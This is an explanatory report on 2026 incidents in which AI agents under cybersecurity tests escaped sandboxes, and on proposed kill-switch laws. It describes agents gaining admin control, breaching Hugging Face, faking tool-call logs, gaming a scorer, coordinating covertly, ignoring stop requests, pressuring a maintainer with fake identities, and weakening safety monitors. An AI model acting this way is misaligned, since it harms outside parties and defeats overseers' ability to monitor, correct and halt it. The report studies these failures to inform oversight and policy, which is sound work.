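In July 2026, AI agents undergoing tests attacked people and companies unconnected to the tests, first at OpenAI and then at the UK institute AISI. Both organisations had switched off safeguards to find out what the models could do. Staff then had to stop the agents without having practised in a drill.

### The test behind the Hugging Face break-in

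OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by submitting a piece of data called a flag, which it is supposed to obtain by attacking its target program. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared server inside OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews of risky actions that the company uses for its customers. Leaving out the filters made sense, because blocking attacks would have lowered the scores. But OpenAI also did not run its existing monitors of models' reasoning on this test, although monitoring without blocking would not have changed the scores.

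ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join these discussions. ExploitGym had in effect become a stress test like PropensityBench, where the permitted method always fails, but nobody had planned it and the agents found a way to reach real systems.

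METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents with help from the safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used the shared server as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

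The agents used the message board to divide up work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the rest.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, which it did not. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR found that most agents seemed more interested in learning how the scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive for the break-in.

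Agents sometimes treated messages from other agents as permission. One hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part and left. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. This resembles the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments, although here nobody controlled what each agent saw.

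The agents also made their own stop requests, with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, to protect shared equipment. These requests didn't always work. One agent complained on the board that another group had "ignored our pause requests".

### How OpenAI stopped its agents

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not end the activity |
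| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded the shared server, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes |
| July 7 | The rebuilt server was running | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
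| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on July 13 | Did not notice |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |
| July 20 | Staff connected the alert to the Hugging Face break-in | Blocked new runs of the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
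| July 23 | Staff reported that all workloads using that family of research models had shut down | Locked down the models' weights |
| July 25 | The investigation continued | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Staff found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family | Shut it down |

Detection had worked more than once before the break-in. On June 27, an alert reached people who could have stopped the run, and they correctly traced it to ExploitGym. They may have seen little cause for alarm because agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so they would expect suspicious activity. Security alerts are least informative during tests like this, which is a reason to agree beforehand on what will end the run.

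The response on July 5 closed the routes that staff knew about. It did not fix the impossible tasks or change the models' learned behavior, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8. OpenAI says the main model had trained during the weeks when an earlier message board existed. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but the model could already have learned to look for such a board. Running the same agents against a closed copy of the rebuilt server might have revealed the new route before the evaluations resumed.

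On July 19, staff first tried to stop the runs five and a half hours after the alert. In the interval, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account. Staff deleted the account at 00:55 UTC the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. A drill that timed only the halt would not have measured that delay.

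Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, the first step that kept them out of its systems. But many of the agents had already stopped running at about the same time early on July 12. METR could not find out why, so nobody can say how much further the break-in would have gone if those agents had kept running.

The checkpoint that staff found on July 29 is an example of a missed instance. OpenAI describes it as little used and reports no harm from it. But staff found it six days after they had reported the whole family shut down. By then the company had been searching for more than a week, and it had every reason to search thoroughly. Staff might have found the checkpoint sooner with an independent list of running models, of the kind a drill needs.

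### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it is unclear how they would have responded. They would have begun stopping the runs more than 18 hours before the breach if they had reacted as quickly as they did on July 19, but the runs would have continued if they had reacted as they did on June 27.

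During the investigation, OpenAI also made its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. A good result on the same incident is therefore weak evidence about how the monitor would perform on the next one, which may look different. OpenAI's account doesn't include a false-alarm rate, and staff who are paged constantly could learn to dismiss the alerts. For a fairer test, OpenAI could test the monitor on incidents that weren't used to develop it and on many ordinary runs.

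The monitor might have caught this incident even without the improvements. The agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, which would have given a monitor that reads reasoning plenty of evidence. METR found that they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. But an agent that learns about the monitor might be more careful.

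OpenAI also claims that production settings greatly reduce this behaviour. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI says the rate "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt that customers get. The technical report attributes this result to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. It also calls the experiments preliminary.

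The claim is hard to assess without the underlying rates. A hundredfold fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%, and showing a rate as low as 0.01% would take tens of thousands of clean runs. OpenAI does not give the number of runs or name the model it tested. It had stopped all use of the main model by July 25, so the result may come from a different one.

A hundredfold fall in the number of attackers, from 700 to seven, might also have left enough agents to cause a break-in. According to METR, a single agent found the exposed credentials and later the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, which others then copied. But seven agents would have had far less help from one another, so the risk of a serious breach could have fallen by more than a factor of 100. Testing agents one at a time can't establish how much the risk would have fallen.

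Production safeguards would plausibly have helped a great deal. METR thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But METR made this judgement in passing, not as a finding, because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checked neither claim.

### How METR investigated

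Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000.

During the first two visits, the investigators relied on about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly every record of an agent that had used the main board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked in the new set for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The larger set led them to revise their report significantly.

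At least 96 of the records, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. All the fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it acknowledges that better ones would have been harder to detect. Anyone who reconstructs an incident from an agent's own log therefore needs a second record that the agent can't access.

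METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR found no case of its analysis agents lying, but says it might have missed one. METR's account is the best independent evidence of how the attacking agents behaved, and it is much stronger on the main events than on individual anecdotes.

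### The UK institute's test

AISI's incident began on July 25, while OpenAI was still cleaning up. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, for a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the filters against cyberattacks.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6-Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

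On July 28, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response on July 19, though AISI had far fewer agents to stop. But the agents had been misbehaving since July 25. Stopping them immediately after the alert would have shortened the incident by at most an hour, while monitoring designed for the evaluation might have shortened it by days. AISI now plans to add such monitoring.

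OpenAI attributes its incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. AISI's incident involved similar factors. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the misbehavior did not require an impossible task. Two such incidents in one month suggest that the combination is less rare than OpenAI implies, at least in hacking tests with the safeguards off.

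Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36%. But some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is greater. AISI said in its first report that it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

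### Replaying the incident

AISI recreated the situation with simulated tools, starting just before the agent submitted its malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The researchers edited the model's compressed summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer.

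With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with 16 pieces. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would cause real harm, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. As in PropensityBench, a model's answers about the rules poorly predicted whether it would follow them.

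The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. This is close to a test of a stop request, and 12% is a high rate of non-compliance, though with so few samples the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an order would normally come from the user or the system prompt, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

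Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported continuing the task, which they take as a sign of motivated reasoning. Such reasoning is a problem for monitors like OpenAI's. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

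AISI also wrote 100 new scenarios to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. Each begins with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge and gives the agent a chance to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
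| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. These explanations come from the models' own reasoning, which may not be accurate, and many runs involved a mixture of reasons.

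Mythos 5's 60% is also much higher than the 21% from the original runs, even though the 60% counts only the final stage of an attack and the 21% counts any unsanctioned action. One likely explanation is that every new scenario starts after several failures, when a model has more reason to try something else. Neither figure is the rate for Mythos 5 in general.

Some models suspected that they were being tested, which makes the models harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would in a real network. The newer Anthropic models often suspected a test of their alignment, which may have made them more restrained, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising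 such tests.

Anthropic published its own assessment in October, on the same day AISI released its findings. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company considered the model's behaviour severe. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement in later models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the training explanation. AISI's data are compatible with either explanation, or with some of both.

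### When users tell an agent to stop

Ordinary users have much less control than a laboratory with a security team. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that the personal assistant OpenClaw had started deleting emails from her inbox. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached the computer it was running on. She thought that when it compressed a long conversation, it had lost her earlier instruction to ask before acting. Anthropic warns about the same risk with Claude Code.

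Yue's stop requests failed, but an enforced stop worked. She could enforce it only because she was close enough to run to the machine. A user whose agent ran in a distant data centre would have needed another switch, such as revoking the agent's access to the email account. This is one person's account, not a controlled test, and it doesn't establish whether the agent read and ignored her messages or received them too late.

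Few well-documented cases exist of real agents that had to be stopped. More often, reports describe agents that broke an instruction they already had. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a study of agents in everyday use in which one agent admitted deleting and archiving large numbers of emails against explicit instructions. Another, told not to change some code, started a second process that made the change. Neither account mentions the user trying to stop the agent partway through, so these cases are evidence of disobedience in general, but only indirect evidence of how agents respond to stop requests.

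Agents can also interfere with the systems that would prompt someone to stop them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### Rates and selective disclosure

Case reports can establish that something happened, how it happened and how long it lasted. The OpenAI incident shows that agents can break out of a sandbox and attack another company without anyone telling them to. Its timeline also gives real delays for steps that drills seldom include, such as the 22 days between the alert on June 27 and the stop on July 19.

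Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the times nothing went wrong, which is usually missing or hard to interpret. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Dividing 700 by the total would give a misleading rate, because most of the agents never found the message board and those that did influenced one another. Counting the whole episode as one failure may be more accurate.

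Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard such failures are to count. In July, the company searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of records that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Those records revealed a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate, because the wider search deliberately included many records in which the model probably had no chance to reach the internet.

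Outsiders learn only about incidents that someone notices and decides to publish. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. An incident that harms nobody outside the company is less likely to become public. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes the results may seem more dangerous than one that does not search.

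Companies can shape even an independent report. OpenAI chose the dates that METR would investigate, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, and it limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but says it knew the report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

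These choices also affect lawmakers, who rely on the published cases, including for the kill-switch bills that followed. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. If the logs also recorded how many agents ran, for how long and with which safeguards, outsiders could begin to estimate how often incidents occur.

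## Surveys, outside reviews and legal requirements

The value of an outside review of a company's safety claims depends on how likely the review is to find a problem. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report assessing the risk from its own models. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

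METR's endorsement is narrower than it may sound, because a more capable model could remove the main reason for it within months. Good evidence that the safeguards work might still apply to the next model. The doubt about detection also makes a reassuring result less informative.

As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods give a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the methods also give "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the reader's estimate only to about 17%. If they give "low" just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same result reduces it to about 3%.

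A check of a kill switch can be just as uninformative. If an inspector only asks whether a company has one, the company will say yes whether or not the switch works. The useful details in a kill-switch law are therefore whether anyone has to trigger the switch as a test, how often, and who examines the result. Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to who must have a switch and who may order its use.

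### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed US proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions annually through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

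A covered company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The bill does not require any test of the capability it mandates, and it sets no maximum time for a halt. DHS would have to issue its rules within 90 days of enactment and could perhaps include a test in them, but the bill does not require it to. DHS could also subpoena records of any drills a company had run.

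Outside verification comes only after an emergency order. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and DHS would then have to check through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This check could be important because a company could honestly confirm a shutdown that had missed something, as OpenAI's staff did in July when they overlooked a checkpoint.

One clause weakens the incentive to run drills. A breach caused by a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause could excuse a switch that failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in time. Because the 30 days start at discovery, a company that never triggers its switch has no known fault to correct. The clause removes one reason to hide a fault that a drill reveals, but it would work better alongside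 a duty to look for faults.

The penalties are otherwise large, at up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. Penalties this large might help with the problem Vermeer described, that companies have poor incentives to use a switch they already have.

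The bill also leaves open what condition a system should be in after a halt. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts a high-risk AI system "in a safe state", though it too sets no schedule for testing the button. The House bill comes closest to the idea of a safe state in its list of measures for DHS to consider, which includes moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

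### Which events would count

DHS could order a stop only after a "covered incident", and companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The term covers interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition excludes anything that happens in red teaming or "other structured testing".

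The table applies these definitions to events of the kinds described in earlier sections. Courts and regulators might read them differently.

| Event | Would it be a covered incident? |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages its own shutdown in a laboratory experiment | No, because it happens in a structured test |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Unclear: the attack began in a test but escaped the controlled environment, and OpenAI had not released one of the models |
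| Researchers find a way around a public model's safeguards | Probably not, unless the model also does something its developer did not intend |
| A personal assistant keeps deleting emails after its user messages it to stop | Probably not, because the user was stopping one job and not shutting down the model behind it |
| A widely sold model disables a monitor during ordinary work, in pursuit of its own goal | Very likely, as a loss-of-control scenario |

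Awkwardly for its sponsors, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that helped to prompt it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model, while the bill excludes tests and covers systems offered to third parties. The exclusion may not have applied, because the bill defines red teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the test was still excluded.

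Excluding tests generally makes sense, because companies might test less if every successful red-team attack triggered a report to the government. A narrower exclusion, covering only tests whose effects stay inside the sandbox, would avoid that problem and still require a report when a test leads to a break-in at another company.

Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the bill also addresses the problems caused by a second incident, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of one of the models, Fable 5. That would make the model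 easier to misuse, but it isn't obviously a covered incident, so DHS might have had no power under the bill to order the June shutdown.

The 15-day reporting deadline is long for an emergency. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, so a report would have been due on August 3, after OpenAI had stopped all use of the main model and shut down the checkpoint it had missed. DHS could act sooner if it heard from someone else, as it might have in this case, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on July 16. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and better monitoring would help with that more than a shorter deadline.

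Outsiders would learn little from the reports that companies did file, because the bill exempts nonpublic information submitted to DHS from federal and state public-records laws. Congress would receive a report on each emergency order, but nobody outside the government could use the other incident reports to estimate how often agents interfere with a shutdown. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, but DHS could publish incident counts without revealing those details.

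### The case for the bill and the case against it

Lieu mainly argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport systems, and that powerful systems can resist human intervention. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust agents with more important work if developers can monitor them and shut them down.

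Beall's comparison is good, but it supports testing at least as much as it supports the bill. Drivers trust brakes partly because manufacturers test them and, in many places, inspectors check them regularly. A customer deciding whether to let an agent run part of a business would learn more from the results of recent drills than from knowing that the law requires a switch.

Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at FLI, points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The experiments on stop requests support his view that such behavior is possible, but they don't establish how often it would happen in actual use. They are also more relevant to some of the bill's four capabilities than to others. A company can end a user's access to a model without the model's cooperation, so a model that ignores stop requests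 would not necessarily defeat the switch, although one that had copied itself elsewhere could.

The sponsors also cite public support. According to Lieu's office, the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, support requiring this kind of guaranteed shutdown capability. The press release doesn't give the question's wording, the sample size or the dates of the poll. Support might be lower if the question mentioned that a mistaken shutdown could interrupt a hospital or a bank. The poll is evidence of what voters want from companies, but it can't show whether companies can deliver it.

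O'Grady (2026) argues in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken US leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, encrypted messages but gave investigators a built-in way to read them. Critics called this a backdoor that others might learn to open.

The comparison only partly fits. Under the bill, DHS would order the company to use the switch rather than operate it, and a shutdown switch doesn't reveal anyone's data. Many companies can already withdraw their models, so some of the danger exists without a law. O'Grady's concern about infrastructure is harder to dismiss. Someone who took over a company's switch, or convincingly forged a DHS order, could stop many agents at once, including ones that a utility or a port relied on. A penetration test could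 look for both weaknesses, but the bill doesn't require one.

### Who may order a stop, and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) say it is "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They connect the demand for kill switches to wider fear of AI, citing a Politico poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

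The House bill answers all three of their questions, some better than others. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order, acting through the director of CISA and in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to a full shutdown.

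The rule on timing is too narrow in one respect and very broad in another. The Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so strong evidence that one was about to happen would not be enough. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the bill as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill does mention a credible risk, but in a passage on the graduated measures DHS should consider for its rules, not in the section on emergency orders.

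However, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum level of harm. An agent that cheats on an ordinary programming job is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. If models cheat at work even a fraction as often as they do in Gray Swan's tests, the Secretary could find grounds for an order almost any day. The proportionality requirement would then be the main restraint, and under the bill the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

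A company would have 48 hours to petition DHS to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime. If DHS did not respond within five days, the petition would count as denied. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Requiring compliance before review suits a real emergency, when waiting for a judge could defeat the order's purpose. It is hard on those affected by a mistaken stop, especially the company's customers. The company would have to notify its customers where practicable, but the bill gives them no appeal of their own.

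The emergency order might also reach the wrong organisation. Under the House bill, it would go to the covered company, which might have no control over the machines where the agent was running. Feldgoise and colleagues note that different incidents need different switches. A company could block a criminal misusing its public model by restricting that person's access. Stopping an agent that had escaped without its operator's knowledge might require several broader switches used together, some of them owned by others.

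Without a law of this kind, officials use whatever powers they have. According to Small Wars Journal, Alan Rozenshtein argues that the June order showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. The House bill would supply a standard, but it would not stop the Commerce Department from using export law again.

The June order was also in effect an unplanned drill. It showed that Anthropic could withdraw two models from every user but not from foreign nationals alone. According to Roll Call, the Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month and Anthropic restored the models, so the episode tested the return to service as well. A planned drill of cutting off only foreign nationals could have revealed the same limitation without interrupting service for everyone else.

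### California's plan for outside verification

California has gone further than the House bill by proposing outside checks of the kill switch. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider, among other ideas, requiring a kill switch for the most advanced models. An outside body, called an independent verification organisation, would check "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. The order places no duty on AI companies.

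*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revives the kill switch and other parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The order cites developments since then, including agents that worked together to defeat security protocols and hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months.

Three other ideas in the order could make the verification more useful. Large developers would have independent verifiers on site to carry out periodic audits. Verifiers would also check the safety reports that companies file with the state, and the incidents that companies must report would include a range of loss-of-control events. An on-site verifier might notice missing records more easily than METR did at OpenAI, where the investigators at first relied on records the company had selected. The verifier would also find it easier to start a drill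 without warning the people on call.

None of this can begin immediately. Newsom had signed a law earlier in September that lets the state certify verification organisations, but the agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria and application process. A law requiring companies to use these organisations would need to allow time for them to be certified and to learn how to test a kill switch.

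Newsom announced the resulting recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch…* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

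A state power of this kind would make it less clear who is in charge. California could order a company to shut down a model while DHS was asking the company to keep it running for a hospital system. If the company could not separate Californian users from others, the state order might also affect users worldwide, much as the June order did. Each additional authority also gives forgers someone else to impersonate, so companies would need a reliable way to check where an order came from.

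### How much regular checks could prove

The phrase "on an ongoing basis" does not specify a frequency, whereas EU rules for algorithmic trading require stress tests as part of an annual self-assessment. The table uses the rule for tests that find no failures to show roughly what different schedules could establish about a kill switch. It assumes that every drill in a year succeeds and that the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies.

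| Schedule | Successful drills in a year | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | 1 | 95% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 53% |
| Monthly | 12 | 22% |
| Weekly | 52 | 5.6% |
| Daily | 365 | 0.8% |

A verifier who witnessed a successful drill every month for a year still could not rule out that the switch fails one time in five. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 successful drills, or almost six years of weekly ones, and the company would probably have replaced the model and much of the software by then.

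Regular drills are more useful for limiting how long a kill switch stays broken than for measuring its failure rate. If a hidden fault is equally likely to appear at any time, and a drill always reveals it, an annual drill leaves it in place for six months on average, compared with about two weeks for a monthly one. A legal minimum frequency would therefore limit how long faults last, even if the drills provided little evidence about the failure rate. Requiring another drill after each major change to the model or its harness would catch many faults even sooner.

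How "efficacy" is defined matters as much as how often it is verified. A verifier could reasonably pass a switch that cuts off access to the model even though a queued job would still run and a stolen credential would still work. To avoid this, a law or standard would have to state which systems the verifier must check, how long to watch for restarts, and how many agents the switch may miss. The House bill would have DHS publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could cover these points, but they would be due 180 days after enactment, about three months after the binding rules.

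### Where the proposals stand

In late November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse in January and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats are about to take the majority and elected him chair of their caucus on November 18. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Kean among the recent proposals to require kill switches.

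A separate federal bill could determine whether California's plan survives. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reporting and risk transparency. A state requirement for independent verification of a kill switch could easily fall under that ban. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws offering more protection than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reported later that month that the revised text had not been published.

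Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. He is also drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", which could add the test and the outside check that his kill-switch bill leaves out.
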